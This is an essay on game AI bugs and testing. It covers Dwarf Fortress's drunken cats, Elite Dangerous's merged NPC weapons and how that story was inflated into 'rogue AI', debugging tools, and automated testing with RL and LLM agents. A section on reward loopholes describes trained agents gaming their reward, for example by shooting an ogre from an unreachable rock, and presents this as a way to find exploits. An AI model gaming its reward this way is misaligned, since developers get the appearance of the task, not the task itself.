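The story of *Oblivion*'s murdered skooma dealer depends on Bethesda's account of its own testing, but two later failures are better documented. In December 2015, cats began dying in *Dwarf Fortress*, and players worked out why on a public bug tracker. In May 2016, computer-controlled ships in *Elite Dangerous* began firing weapons that should not have existed, and a programmer at the studio explained the fault on its forum. Only the cats' deaths were emergent in the sense of following from the game's rules, although both failures became famous for surprising their developers.

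### How the cats got drunk

In *Dwarf Fortress*, the player runs a settlement of dwarves in a mountainside. The player orders tunnels dug and tables built, and the dwarves eat, drink and socialize on their own. Tarn Adams, the game's only programmer, makes it with his brother Zach. In Stack Overflow's *You don't need a math PhD to play Dwarf Fortress* (2021), Tarn Adams describes his aim as a fantasy world simulator that helps players tell stories.

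A version of *Dwarf Fortress* released on December 1, 2015 added taverns and made alcohol cause drunkenness, unconsciousness and death. Adams, who calls himself Toady One online, had expected heavy drinking and gave dwarves extra resistance to alcohol in October (Toady One, 2015, *Dwarf Fortress Development Log*). Cats don't order alcohol, so he had no obvious reason to give them the same resistance.

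Adams later explained in PC Gamer's *How cats get drunk in Dwarf Fortress* how the alcohol reached them:

1. A dwarf spills a drink on the tavern floor.
2. A cat walks through it and gets alcohol on its paws. Adams had written this rule about eight years earlier so that creatures could leave bloody footprints, and it now covered any liquid.
3. The cat licks itself clean.
4. It swallows what it licks off. Adams added this on a whim, reasoning that cats get hairballs and so must swallow something.
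5. The game counts what the cat swallows as a full dose, which for alcohol is a whole mug.
6. The game works out the effect of that dose on a body the size of a cat.

The only error was in how much alcohol a cat swallowed when it cleaned itself. Adams wasn't thinking about drunkenness when he wrote the cleaning rule, so he had no reason to worry about the amount.

If a dwarf weighs 60 kilograms and a cat weighs 5, a mug of beer gives the cat twelve times the alcohol concentration it gives the dwarf, even before counting the dwarf's extra resistance. If the game had counted the film of beer on the cat's paws as a hundredth of a mug, the cat would have had about an eighth of the concentration of a dwarf who drank a full mug.

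### How players found the cause

FortunaDraken (2015) reported the problem on December 3 in *Cats dying for no reason*. Two cats had died covered in vomit, with no record of a fight. Other players already suspected alcohol, but FortunaDraken had confined the second cat to a food store with no drink in it. One of the tracker's managers had also lost several cats and noticed that no other kind of animal seemed to be dying.

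Two days later, a player guessed that drink was spilling onto the cats and that they were cleaning it off. On December 7, another pointed out that the cats' self-cleaning action had a tag for swallowing, which supported the guess. A third asked whether licking off a coating of alcohol counted as drinking a full serving. Adams confirmed the next day that it was like drinking a whole mug of beer. He reduced the effect of anything a creature licks off its body, but kept the report open because he wasn't sure he had found the only cause. The fix came out on December 12, and in February a player reported that it seemed to have worked.

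According to a separate report, tavern keepers were causing the deaths by serving drinks to animals. This was a reasonable guess, but it would not explain why only cats seemed to be dying.

The same version had a similar bug in sparring. Adams found a reversed check on a dwarf's caution. For example, if a dwarf with caution *c*, between 0 and 1, should strike with probability 1 − *c*, the reversed check makes that probability *c*. A dwarf with a caution of 0.45 then strikes 45 percent of the time instead of 55, which hardly anyone would notice. The error did little harm until another rule reduced the caution of drunken dwarves to zero. They never struck, so two of them would stand facing each other without throwing a blow.

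### The weapons in *Elite Dangerous*

In the space game *Elite Dangerous*, players can share a galaxy with each other and with computer-controlled pilots (NPCs). In late May 2016, the game's developer, Frontier, released update 2.1, *The Engineers*, which introduced specialists who modify ships' equipment. The update also made high-ranking NPCs fight better and gave some of them modified weapons.

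Eurogamer's *Elite* (2016) reports that NPCs pulled players out of fast travel to fight more often than before, sometimes when the player had no valuable cargo and was not a wanted criminal. Some attackers could destroy a ship within seconds. Many players, including experienced ones, would fly only warships or very fast ships.

Frontier responded at the end of May by removing almost all the new modifications from NPCs. In *NPC AI, Engineers and Bi-Weave Shields*, it also asked players for evidence of faulty weapons. Zac Antonaci, Frontier's head of community management, then attributed the problem in *NPC AI update* to a networking fault that had merged the statistics of different weapons, producing, for example, a rail gun with a pulse laser's rate of fire.

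On June 1, Frontier programmer Allen (2016) gave the full explanation in *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Each weapon has 40 to 50 values, such as its range and how quickly its beam fades. The software finds these values through a *pointer*, which records where they are in memory. Before the update, the pointer led to a fixed set of values. Allen had changed it so that it could also lead to a set built from an ordinary weapon plus its modifications.

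In Elite Dangerous, players' computers run the NPCs near them. When a player flies out of range, another player's computer takes over those NPCs. This handover sometimes left a weapon's pointer leading to another weapon's values. Those values were valid, so the software's automatic checks didn't detect a problem.

A rail gun might end up with the values of a slugshot, a weapon that works like a shotgun. The software then used the slugshot's values for power, heat and ammunition, and called for twelve shots. But the part that produced the shots still treated the weapon as a rail gun, so it fired twelve rail gun shots. Two bursts would destroy a ship that could survive 23 such shots. In some cases the extra shots were only a visual effect, but in others they did full damage. In testing, Allen saw a huge plasma accelerator fire on every frame because it had a beam laser's values.

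The fault never affected players' own weapons, because a player's ship never needs a handover. A moderator in the same discussion reasoned that solo players should not have seen it either, and one solo player said he never had. It is less clear why nobody reported it during the public beta. One tester had flown mostly alone or in a private group, but another had often fought in open play and noticed nothing odd.

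### Fixes and refunds

Frontier's patch in early June stopped NPCs from getting hybrid weapons. According to Brett C's patch notes, it also stopped some NPCs from attacking players allied with the same superpower and made the highest-ranked opponents rarer, both in general and on missions. Frontier also refunded all insurance costs players had paid to replace ships since the update.

The complaints continued, partly because NPC ships had a second fault. Brookes, the game's director, wrote in the notes for a patch later that month that it corrected how NPC ships damped their rotation, and that only pilots of the two highest ranks would now be guaranteed modified equipment. A player in Frontier's *Insurance Reimbursements & Revivals* explained that the rotation fault had let large ships outmaneuver much smaller ones. Frontier refunded losses from June 3 to June 22 and restored ships that players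 had not paid to replace.

Players in those weeks therefore faced opponents that Frontier had intentionally made stronger, ships that turned too fast, and, for the first few days, hybrid weapons. We can't tell from their complaints how much harm the weapons did on their own.

### The story of an inventive AI

Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016) described the AI as "crafting super weapons", and PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* also described it as building its own weapons. Both articles quoted Antonaci, whose statement that the networking fault "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats and abilities" may have encouraged this description. In Allen's account, no character chose to merge anything. The software that controlled when characters attacked had no goal of improving their weapons and no action for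 doing so.

Massively OP pointed readers to the technical explanation and summarized the fault as weapon values combining in ways they should not have. The AI Incident Database's *Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game* lists eleven press reports and, more than ten years later, still gives the more dramatic version, in which an AI system "went rogue" and began to create weapons. It classifies the incident as a problem of "specification", meaning that the system's behavior did not match its designer's intentions, which is true of almost any bug. A researcher who used the entry as an example of AI inventing weapons would be mistaken.

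### Three kinds of surprising bug

| Kind of bug | Example | How to find the cause | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction of correct rules | A warship and a space station shoot at each other | Reconstruct the events, since each rule works on its own | Decide whether the result is welcome, then add an exception or leave it |
| Interaction with one wrong value | Cats die of drink | Follow the chain and check the quantity at each step | Correct the value and keep the rules |
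| Ordinary defect described as emergence | A rail gun fires twelve shots | Find the conditions in which it happens, then inspect the code | Correct the code |

The warship also comes from *Elite Dangerous*. PC Gamer's *Elite* recounts that somebody, possibly a player, fired on it near a station called Hudson Dock. The warship fired back, missed and hit the station. The station returned fire, and the two kept shooting at each other. By the time Frontier intervened, the warship was down to 26 percent hull strength and had a bounty of 72,000 credits. If that account is right, each side did what its rules required, and there was no wrong number to correct. A developer could make stations ignore stray shots from friendly ships, but would have to consider whether players could exploit the exception.

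One way to tell an emergent bug from an ordinary defect is to ask whether someone who knew the game's rules and numbers, but nothing else about its code, could have predicted the result. The cat bug was predictable in this sense, and players came close to predicting it. The rail gun bug was not, because the software failed to use the values that the rules gave a rail gun.

Emergence should mean more than an interaction between pieces of code. Otherwise most difficult bugs would be emergent, and the word would no longer help a developer decide whether to change a rule, a number or the code. The rail gun's behavior also came from an interaction, but that isn't enough to call it emergent. Allen blamed a combination of network handovers, performance optimizations and his own misunderstanding of a networking function, and PCGamesN wrote of unconnected factors coming together.

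Some cases are hard to classify. Brookes's notes mention a lost flag, a single yes-or-no setting, that turned beam lasers into pulse lasers in the game's arena mode. The game would then have treated a beam's damage per second as damage per shot and fired every 0.66 seconds, so a beam that should do 30 damage a second would do about 45. This is an ordinary defect in that the software lost data, but correcting one value is enough to fix it.

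An ordinary bug can also produce elaborate results if the game's rules are flexible. Allen noted that *Elite* allows almost any combination of weapon values, so the hybrids worked instead of crashing the game. A *Dwarf Fortress* statue called Planepacked had a similar origin. Dwarves sometimes feel compelled to make a special object, usually from about four to six materials. One such job failed to stop, and each new material added a decoration that could refer to the world's history or to other objects. The finished statue depicted the world's whole history and included 73 images of itself.

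The weapons fault is poor evidence that unforeseen behavior does more harm than good, at least if the claim is about letting characters' rules interact. A pilot following a fully scripted attack would have fired the same twelve shots. The cat deaths are better evidence because they did result from interacting rules. But Adams only had to reduce one effect, which he did five days after the first report, and he could leave the rest of the chain in place.

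### Why players enjoyed one bug and resented the other

The drunken cats became a popular bug, although Adams told an interviewer that "You shouldn't have popular bugs". A comment quoting his explanation in the MetaFilter thread *Its amazing when you have professional people design a front end* (2016) received 55 favorites, and PC Gamer's *Dwarf Fortress & Caves of Qud roundtable* later used a drunken cat to introduce the game. One player on the bug tracker said he could do without "the cat massacre", though he enjoyed the drunken brawls.

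Players of *Elite* had more to lose. One casual player said the 3.6 million credits he paid to replace a ship amounted to two days of play. The refunds returned such payments, but another player, who put his losses at about 30 million credits and seven hours, complained that his refund did not cover his cargo and missions.

The cats' owners could also investigate by looking at the vomit, checking where a cat had been and looking up what cleaning did. *Elite* players could record a ship firing impossibly fast, but they couldn't see the pointers in the game's code. After Allen explained the bug, many in the discussion thanked him, and several asked for a plasma beam. Knowing the cause seems to have made the bug entertaining, though the players who read his long technical post may not be the ones who had lost the most.

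The two developers also promised different things. Adams offers a world that produces strange stories, such as a cat dying from licking beer off its paws. Frontier said it wanted combat to be challenging without spoiling players' day-to-day enjoyment, and admitted that the update had not achieved this.

These differences occur together, so the two bugs can't show which matters most. The fight at Hudson Dock, also in *Elite*, suggests that players' losses matter a great deal. The fight mainly damaged a warship and a station that no player owned, and Frontier made it part of the game's official story.

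## Finding out why a character did something

The third premise of the argument for authored behavior is that a designer must be able to foresee, adjust and repair what a character does. The drunken cats of *Dwarf Fortress* show that a designer can repair behavior they didn't foresee, as long as people can check each step that led to it. A character is *debuggable* if a developer can find out, for anything it does, what it knew, which options it considered, and what would have changed its choice.

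Suppose somebody fires a gun 15 meters from a prison guard, and the guard keeps patrolling. He may not have heard the shot, he may have heard it but chosen to keep patrolling, or he may have decided to investigate but found no route. All three look the same to a tester, but each needs a different fix.

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, Guerrilla Games' page for a talk on the computer-controlled players in *Killzone Shadow Fall*, describes how debugging game AI changed. When the AI was simple, developers confirmed that a character did the one thing they expected. Later, they mostly had to ask "why?" or "why not?"

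### Displaying what a character knows

Dmitriy Iassenev, who built the offline simulation in *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.*, told Champandard and Kumar that each component of a character should have its own debugging display. He advised drawing the character's path in the game world at every stage of smoothing, along with cover information and the checks that determine whom the character can see. His team also built a screen that showed all the data about one character. He found pausing the game or changing its speed invaluable for problems with movement and animation.

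Studios can now get many of these displays ready-made. Unreal Engine, Epic Games' software for building games, includes a debugger that developers can open during play. According to *AI Debugging in Unreal Engine*, it shows where a character can walk, which branch of its behavior tree is running and what is on its *blackboard*, the store of facts that the tree consults. It also displays the character's sight and hearing and marks where it last saw the player. When a character is choosing where to stand, the debugger draws the candidate positions as spheres with their scores, so the developer can see the rejected options too.

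Characters with their own senses and memory, like those in *Halo*, can be wrong about where the player is. An enemy who fires at an empty corner may be working correctly if he last saw the player there. To explain the shot, a developer has to compare the character's belief with the player's actual position.

Developers also misjudge characters. *AI Debugger*, the manual for a tool in the CryEngine game engine, gives the example of a developer who hides in a bush and gets shot. He can't tell from the shot whether the character cheated or the bush failed to hide him.

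### Recording and replaying a decision

According to the same manual, odd behavior often results from a bad decision some time earlier that set off a chain of failures. David Young points out in *Debugging AI with Instant In-Game Scrubbing*, a chapter of *Game AI Pro 3*, that by the time anyone notices the behavior, the game may have discarded the information that would explain it.

One remedy is a log that developers can search by time. Epic Games' *Visual Logger in Unreal Engine* describes a tool that records text, shapes and a snapshot of a character's state as the game runs. The developer can drag a marker along a timeline to review any moment. This can reveal a value that changed for a single frame, which lasts about 17 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. But the tool records only what a programmer has set it to record. If nobody logged the guard's hearing, the timeline won't show whether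 he heard the shot. CryEngine's *AI Recorder* suggests giving testers a key to press whenever they see something odd, so the programmer knows where to look in the recording.

*Deterministic replay* records the causes of events and runs the game again. A program is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Games from Within's *Back to The Future (Part 1)*, an article from 2008, explains the method:

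1. At the start, save the *seed*, the number from which the game computes its whole sequence of random numbers.
2. In every frame, save the clock and the state of the players' controllers.
3. To replay the session, run the game with the saved values in place of live ones.
4. To check the replay, save some results as well, such as characters' positions, and flag the first frame in which they differ.

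The inputs for two players take up 52 bytes a frame, so 20 minutes at 60 frames a second needs about 3.6 megabytes. The clock affects replay because games move characters according to the time since the last frame. A guard walking at 1.5 meters a second moves 2.5 centimeters in a sixtieth of a second and 5 centimeters in a thirtieth. Replay therefore needs either the original time steps or a game that always uses fixed steps. With fixed steps and the graphics turned off, the game in the article could run through ten minutes of play in about one minute.

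A small difference early in a replay can grow until the replay has little in common with the original session. The article and its sequel, Games from Within's *Back to the Future (Part 2)*, list many ways this happens.

| What breaks the replay | Why | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A changed game | Even a small adjustment to a character can alter later events | Save the version number with the recording |
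| A different build of the same version | Debugging and release builds may round numbers differently | Treat them as different versions |
| A variable that nobody set | It holds whatever was in memory before | Use tools that search the code for such variables |
| Loading in the background | Loads finish at different times | Record when each load finished, and make the replay match |
| Messages from other players | They are inputs too | Record the actions they caused |
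| Several processors at once | Their work may finish in a different order | Sort the results before using them |
| Shared random numbers | A testing tool that draws from the game's sequence shifts all later draws | Give the tool its own sequence |

The remedy for multiple processors is only partial, and according to the sequel, perfect determinism on them takes serious work. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* mentions a related obstacle for agents built on language models, which is that the same input might lead to different outputs.

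In the conference talk *Implementing a Rewindable Instant Replay System for Temporal Debugging*, Mark Wesley argued that recording the game's state is "far superior" to deterministic replay for debugging, and that a basic version takes only a few days to build. But the recordings can get large. A game that saves 200 bytes about each of 100 characters in every frame records 1.2 megabytes a second, or 1.4 gigabytes in 20 minutes, so the developer may have to keep only the last minute or so.

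A recording of states reliably shows what the guard knew and did, even after the programmers have changed the game. But the guard makes no decisions during playback, so the developer can't move the gunshot closer and see whether the guard reacts. Deterministic replay allows this because it runs the game again.

### The ignored gunshot in a behavior tree

*Halo 2* used a behavior tree, which Isla described in his 2005 paper. Each behavior has a yes-or-no test for whether it is relevant, and the game usually runs the first relevant behavior on a list ordered by priority. The game adds some behaviors to the list only after a particular event, such as the death of a leader, and removes them after a second or two, so it doesn't have to check for the event in every frame.

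Suppose the prison game treats gunshots this way, and unlocking a gate has a higher priority than investigating a noise. The log reads:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.0 s | The guard starts to unlock the gate, which takes 3 seconds |
| 10.4 s | He hears a shot, and "investigate noise" joins the list for 2 seconds |
| 12.4 s | "Investigate noise" leaves the list |
| 13.0 s | The gate opens, and he resumes his patrol |

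All three answers are in the log: the guard heard the shot, the tree evaluated "investigate noise", and the gate had higher priority. If the shot had come after 11.0 seconds, "investigate noise" would still have been on the list when he finished with the gate, and he would have gone to look. The programmer can fix the bug by keeping "investigate noise" on the list for four seconds.

A live display may not be enough to find a bug like this one. According to Packt's *Debugging behavior trees*, Unreal's editor highlights the branch that is running and shows which conditions are blocked. But a programmer who checks it after 13 seconds sees only a guard patrolling normally. Running the scene again may not reproduce the bug, which affects only shots fired in the first second of the unlocking.

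### The same gunshot in a scoring system

Now suppose the software scores each option and picks the highest. Patrolling scores 1. The score for investigating is 4 multiplied by three factors between 0 and 1 that measure how close the noise was, how alert the guard is and how new the noise is to him. The log shows 4 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.36, so he keeps patrolling.

The programmer can find what would have changed the choice by raising one factor at a time to its maximum.

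| Factor | Logged value | Score if this factor alone were 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Alertness | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Newness | 0.2 | 1.80 |

The guard didn't investigate the gunshot because its newness score was low, and only newness could have made him investigate. The score was low because the player had thrown a bottle shortly before, and the rule that stops players from repeatedly distracting guards counted the gunshot as another bottle. The programmer can fix this by counting gunshots separately.

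A log is harder to interpret when the system chooses at random. In the system Dill and colleagues describe, each option has a rank and a weight. The system keeps only the highest-ranked options and usually chooses among them with probabilities proportional to their weights. If investigating has a weight of 3 and patrolling a weight of 1, the guard ignores a quarter of all gunshots even when the system is working correctly. The log must therefore include the random draw. Dill and colleagues also agreed to rank ordinary options around 0 and urgent ones around 10, so a programmer who saw a rank of 0 for the response to a gunshot would immediately recognize the mistake.

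Isla preferred yes-or-no conditions because he thought it almost impossible to set precise priorities among twenty or more options by adjusting scores. The guard's log isn't evidence against his view, because a programmer can use it to explain one decision but not to predict how a new weight will affect all the others.

### The same gunshot in a neural network

Suppose instead that the guard's policy is a small trained network with 100 inputs, two layers of 256 units and five possible actions. Each decision takes 92,416 multiplications, and the developer can log every multiplication.

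The inputs and outputs in this log are useful. One input shows that the sound reached the network, and the outputs give investigating a probability of 0.12 and patrolling 0.81. The developer can also change an input and run the network again. If switching off a nearby lamp raises the probability of investigating to 0.70, the lamp was part of the reason it was low.

The log doesn't show the developer why a lamp should matter. The numbers in between have no labels such as "newness", and no single number corresponds to a rule about lamps. Perhaps most of the shots near lamps in training came from a firing range, where investigating earned no reward. The developer would have to check the training data for evidence of that. He also has to test whether the lamp has the same effect in the rain. Even when he understands the fault, he still has to retrain the guard.

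A network with a memory of earlier moments makes the first question harder to answer too. The sound may be stored in that memory, but a developer can't read it the way he can read a blackboard.

The developer of the Go program KataGo could inspect every number in its network but still had only a probable explanation for its weakness involving rings of stones.

### When a complete record is hard to understand

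A complete log can also be hard to understand, even when people wrote every rule by hand. Isla noted that complexity takes up "mental bandwidth", and that developers who can no longer reason about a system lose control of it. With about three parameters per behavior, 115 behaviors and 30 character types, *Halo 2* could have had 10,350 numbers to maintain. A designer could look up any of them and still not know which one made an enemy "feel wrong".

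A character's behavior is harder to explain when characters react to each other. Suppose only one guard at a time may investigate a noise. The first guard ignores a gunshot because a second has claimed it. The second then turns back because a third has raised an alarm elsewhere. Each guard's log is short and correct, but nobody could tell from a single log why no guard came. If every decision depends on two earlier decisions by other characters, going back five steps can involve 62 earlier decisions. As with Tale-Spin, somebody must pick out the few facts that matter.

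This is a good objection to treating a complete log as proof that a character is debuggable, because the explanation must also be short enough for a person to follow. But the objection doesn't favor authored behavior over emergent behavior in general. Developers wrote *Halo 2*'s system by hand, and it had thousands of possible settings, while the cats' deaths were emergent and took six steps to explain.

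Isla's team tried to keep explanations of characters' behavior short. For example, an ally should normally fight rather than get into a nearby vehicle, but should get in if the player is already inside. The programmers handled this by putting a separate entry for the player's vehicle above fighting in the priority list, instead of adjusting scores until the ally behaved correctly. Such an entry could also log that the software had reached it, without making the character do anything. Programmers had to name each of these entries in a global list, so they were unlikely to forget a special case.

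The team reduced the number of settings by letting one character inherit them from another, its parent. A white Elite is tougher and fights more aggressively than a red one but is otherwise identical, so its file needs only the settings for toughness and fighting. A designer who thinks the white Elite is too aggressive has far fewer numbers to check. However, a value missing from the white Elite's file may come from its parent's file, or from the file of that parent's own parent.

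Designers, as well as programmers, need to be able to read these explanations. GDC Vault's *AI Behavior Editing and Debugging in 'Tom Clancy's The Division'* describes a game whose designers had to create, edit and debug characters' behavior themselves. *Halo 2* let designers use *styles*, which are lists of the behaviors a character is allowed or forbidden to use in a particular fight. The wrong style could forbid so many behaviors that the character seemed to act at random or had nothing it could do. Designers therefore usually chose from a small library of styles that the lead designer and the AI programmer had approved.

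## Testing behavior that nobody wrote down

Developers can use a log to find out why a guard ignored a gunshot, but only after someone notices that he did. When behavior emerges from rules, faults are hard to notice because testers have no description of the right outcome, and there are far more situations than they can try.

### Deciding what counts as a fault

In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever testers use to judge whether a result is right. The prison guard's timetable is one example. It puts him in the canteen at noon, so if he is anywhere else, something is wrong. There is no such document for the guard who gets food when he is hungry. A tester who sees him rob a prisoner of an apple has to ask the designer whether that is right, and the designer may never have thought about it.

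Some results are wrong no matter what the characters were meant to do. The game should never crash, no character should fall through the floor, and the characters a quest needs should stay alive. Software can check these conditions after every simulated day. Such a check would have caught the death of *Oblivion*'s skooma dealer, but not the guard who chased a deer, because someone would have had to imagine that behavior first and list it as a fault.

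### Pairs, triples and rare faults

A game with 40 types of object has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible triples. At one minute per combination, testing all the pairs takes 13 hours and testing all the triples takes 165 hours. Testing the 91,390 groups of four takes more than 1,500 hours. Adding a 41st type creates 40 new pairs and 780 new triples.

These figures don't account for order, distance or time. A tester who put a cat next to a mug of beer in *Dwarf Fortress* would have seen nothing wrong until the beer spilled and the cat washed its paws.

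Designers can reduce the number of interactions to test by limiting which types can affect each other. In *Breath of the Wild*, materials cannot change other materials. Under that rule, if 5 of the 40 types were elements and 35 were materials, only 185 of the 780 pairs could interact.

Rare faults are a separate problem, because a test that passes once may fail the next time. If a fault occurs with probability *p* each time a situation arises, the chance of seeing no fault in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. So after 1,000 clean runs, a studio can say with 95 percent confidence only that the fault occurs less than about 0.3 percent of the time. If a million players each meet the situation once, up to about 3,000 of them could still see the fault.

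The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so a studio that wants to allow at most ten failures in a million runs needs 300,000 clean ones. At a minute each, they take 208 days on one machine running a single copy of the game, or 25 hours with 200 copies running at once. The runs also have to resemble what players do. If a bot always enters the prison by the same door, a thousand clean runs provide no evidence about what happens when a player uses the other door.

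### Human testers, scripts and random input

Human testers can notice that a fight is dull or that a remark sounds silly even if nobody told them to check for it. But they are slow and expensive, and they tend to play a game the way its designers intended.

A scripted bot follows instructions, such as walking to the canteen, opening the door and checking that the guard turns round. *A Survey of Video Game Testing* (2021) lists conference talks about automated tests for *Call of Duty* and the pirate game *Sea of Thieves*. Scripts are good at confirming that existing features still work, but they test only what their writers thought of, and small changes break them. If a designer moves the canteen door, the bot still goes to the door's old position and the test fails.

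Random input needs no script and produces actions that no sensible tester would try, but it rarely gets far into a game. Suppose escaping from a cell takes ten correct presses in a row on a controller with eight buttons. A random sequence of ten presses succeeds about once in 1.07 billion attempts. At one attempt per second, escaping would take about 34 years on average.

If the software could recognize each correct press and save the game there, that would cut the average number of presses needed to about 80. Lu, Stevenson and Verwey applied this idea to large maps in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*. Their program saves checkpoints in new places and explores further from the promising ones, looking for spots where a player would fall through the floor or get stuck in a wall.

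Testing simple games doesn't require sophisticated methods. *A Unified Framework for Mini-game Testing* (2023) describes a tool that finds the buttons and sliders in the screen image and operates them. In 30 days it tested 76,000 small games inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat and found 22,144 bugs, about three for every ten games.

### Agents trained to play

In *reinforcement learning*, software tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to a higher numerical reward. Game testers became interested in it because some faults appear only after a difficult fight or a long quest, which random input seldom completes.

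*Wuji* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2019) derived four oracles, or rules for detecting bugs, from 1,349 real bugs in four commercial games. An agent trained only to win may take the safest route and see little of the game, while one trained only to explore may never survive the first fight. Wuji combines reinforcement learning with evolution to balance the two aims. In methods of this kind, software keeps a population of agents and discards any agent that another beats at both winning and exploring. For example, an agent that finishes two quests and visits 300 places is discarded if another finishes three and visits 400. An agent that finishes five quests and visits 100 places is kept because it finishes more quests than either.

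Wuji found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the developers confirmed. *A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021) reports contacting Wuji's creators but being unable to get the program for a comparison. *AutoRPG* (2026) notes that testing programs like Wuji need access to a game's internal functions and typically run on servers, so they can't show how the game performs on a player's phone.

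Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at Electronic Arts tested agents in small rooms with deliberate faults (*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agents moved as a player with a controller would, instead of following the game's map of walkable ground. They earned reward for moving toward a goal and lost the same amount for moving away, so they gained nothing by pacing back and forth.

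One wall looked solid but had no collision data. A scripted bot followed its map around the wall, while the learning agents found they could walk through it. Another room had five places where a player would get stuck. The researchers marked each agent's position when its time ran out, and the marks showed all five places.

The system performed 30,000 actions a second, as many as 3,000 people performing ten each. But a trained agent tends to repeat its best route, whereas early in training the agents had spread out over the whole map. A studio that wants broad coverage should therefore keep the training records as well as the final result.

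These tests show that the method can find faults of a known type in a small space. Bergdahl and colleagues concluded from production experience that learning should complement scripts and works best on single, isolated tasks. In *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022), people who were asked about another method based on reinforcement learning did not think it was applicable in practice. By 2023, researchers at Electronic Arts had turned to the obstacles to using such agents in big-budget games (*Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing*, 2023).

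### Loopholes in the reward

Developers who use reinforcement learning often complain that an agent collects the reward without doing what they wanted. Testers can use this tendency to find exploits. Suppose an agent gains a point for each point of damage it does to an ogre and loses one for each point it takes. An ordinary fight might earn 400 − 150 = 250 points, while shooting from a rock that the ogre can't reach earns the full 400. Once the agent happens to try the rock, training will make it go there more and more often, even though nobody at the studio anticipated the tactic.

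Bergdahl and colleagues argue that it helps testing when an agent has no built-in assumptions about how people are supposed to play. A human tester knows that walls are solid, so seldom walks into them to check. The program that beat KataGo by building rings of stones also searched for loopholes, and a studio could train an agent in the same way against its own characters.

But an agent finds only the loopholes that increase its reward. An agent rewarded for killing ogres has no reason to put a bucket over a shopkeeper's head, but it might have one if it were rewarded for the value of the goods it carried out of the shop. The reward can also have loopholes that aren't faults in the game. If dead ogres return after a minute, the agent may wait beside their cave and kill them each time they return, which the designer may not mind.

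Even when the agent finds a real exploit, the test shows only that a player can reach the rock and win from there. It doesn't show whether players will find this dull, unfair or funny, because the agent doesn't get bored, however many ogres it kills from the same rock. It also wouldn't flag a guard saying something embarrassing as he died, unless somebody had included that in the reward.

### Copying players to measure difficulty

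Designers of King's puzzle game *Candy Crush Saga* mainly need to know how hard a new level will be. Gudmundsson, Eisen and colleagues trained a network on records of real play to predict the move a person would most likely make, then used it to predict the difficulty of new levels (*Human-Like Playtesting with Deep Learning*, 2018).

In slides by Asadi (2019), of King, the network receives the board as more than 100 layers of yes-or-no values and gives a probability for each of 144 moves, one for each pair of neighboring squares on a nine-by-nine board. If such a bot wins 300 of 1,000 attempts, its success rate is 30 percent, give or take about 3 points. The studio still has to learn from older levels how the bot's success rate compares with that of human players.

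Bergdahl and colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by how long an agent takes to learn a task. Their agents needed 88 million frames to reach 80 percent of the top score in the simplest room and 342 million in the one with moving platforms. They did not compare these figures with how hard people found the rooms. King's method is more closely tied to players because it learns from records of their play. It is probably less reliable for a level with a new kind of piece, since the network could not have been trained on anyone using it.

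GamesIndustry.biz's *How King is using AI to speed up development* reports that the bot has cut the time designers spend adjusting levels. In mobilegamer.biz's *How King balances human and AI-powered design in Candy Crush Saga*, Asadi says King runs the bot thousands of times on a level, and designers then decide whether the result is what they intended.

### Language models as testers

A language model already knows a good deal about games. It can read that a quest requires six dead bandits and notice that the quest ended after five. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing*, built a tester called TITAN around OpenAI's GPT-4o for online role-playing games. It works in a loop:

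1. Software reduces the state of the game to a short description, for example by reporting health as high, medium or low.
2. Rules and the model together suggest about five sensible actions, and the model usually picks one of them.
3. After 20 actions without progress, the model receives a screenshot and a summary of what it has tried, and looks for another approach or a possible bug.
4. Separate monitors report crashes, stalled quests and actions that take much longer than usual.

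The researchers tried it on 20 tasks in two commercial games, using bugs the developers already knew about. The table gives results for one of the games, a martial arts game for PC. ReAct is a standard method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting. The researchers rebuilt Wuji from its published description.

| Tester | Tasks completed | Game states visited | Bugs found | Total minutes |
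|---|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 96% | 72% | 9 | 704 |
| ReAct | 84% | 50% | 5 | 649 |
| Wuji | 74% | 63% | 5 | 777 |
| Professional testers | 100% | 27% | 2 | 1,138 |

TITAN also found bugs in the second game, but the paper's tables give conflicting counts of what the other testers found there. TITAN uncovered four previously unknown bugs too. In one, the game froze if the player used an item through an on-screen button instead of the inventory. Wuji always used the inventory, so it never triggered the freeze.

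The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, because the three testers were new to these games and concentrated on finishing the tasks. That explains why they completed everything and saw so little. Testers hunting for faults would probably have found more. TITAN also had a false alarm rate of 30 percent. Even so, the paper reports that eight commercial testing operations use it.

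A harder test gives the model no list of things that could be wrong. Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, had AI agents build 30 small games, which contained 124 bugs that human experts confirmed. The best model they tried, Claude Opus 4.6, found 60 of the bugs (48 percent) when it had the design documents and source code, and 44 (35 percent) without them. It found most of the easy bugs, which are visible at a glance, within 300 steps. It was still finding hard bugs, which show up only when a tester compares events far apart, at 500 steps. The cats' deaths in *Dwarf Fortress* would probably have counted as hard bugs.

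Newer models may well do better, but the score may also be too high. The candidate bugs came from an automated tester's reports, so the 124 confirmed bugs don't include any that the tester missed. The score also doesn't count false alarms, which were common in those reports. The experts rejected 254 of the 378 candidates.

*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) tries to give credit for faults that nobody planted. An agent plays a quest without access to the code and reports anything odd. A second model, which can read the code and the list of planted bugs, checks each report. A real problem that isn't on the list counts as an extra bug. This comes closer to testing emergent behavior, but the check still depends on a guess about what the designer intended.

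### What studios say they use

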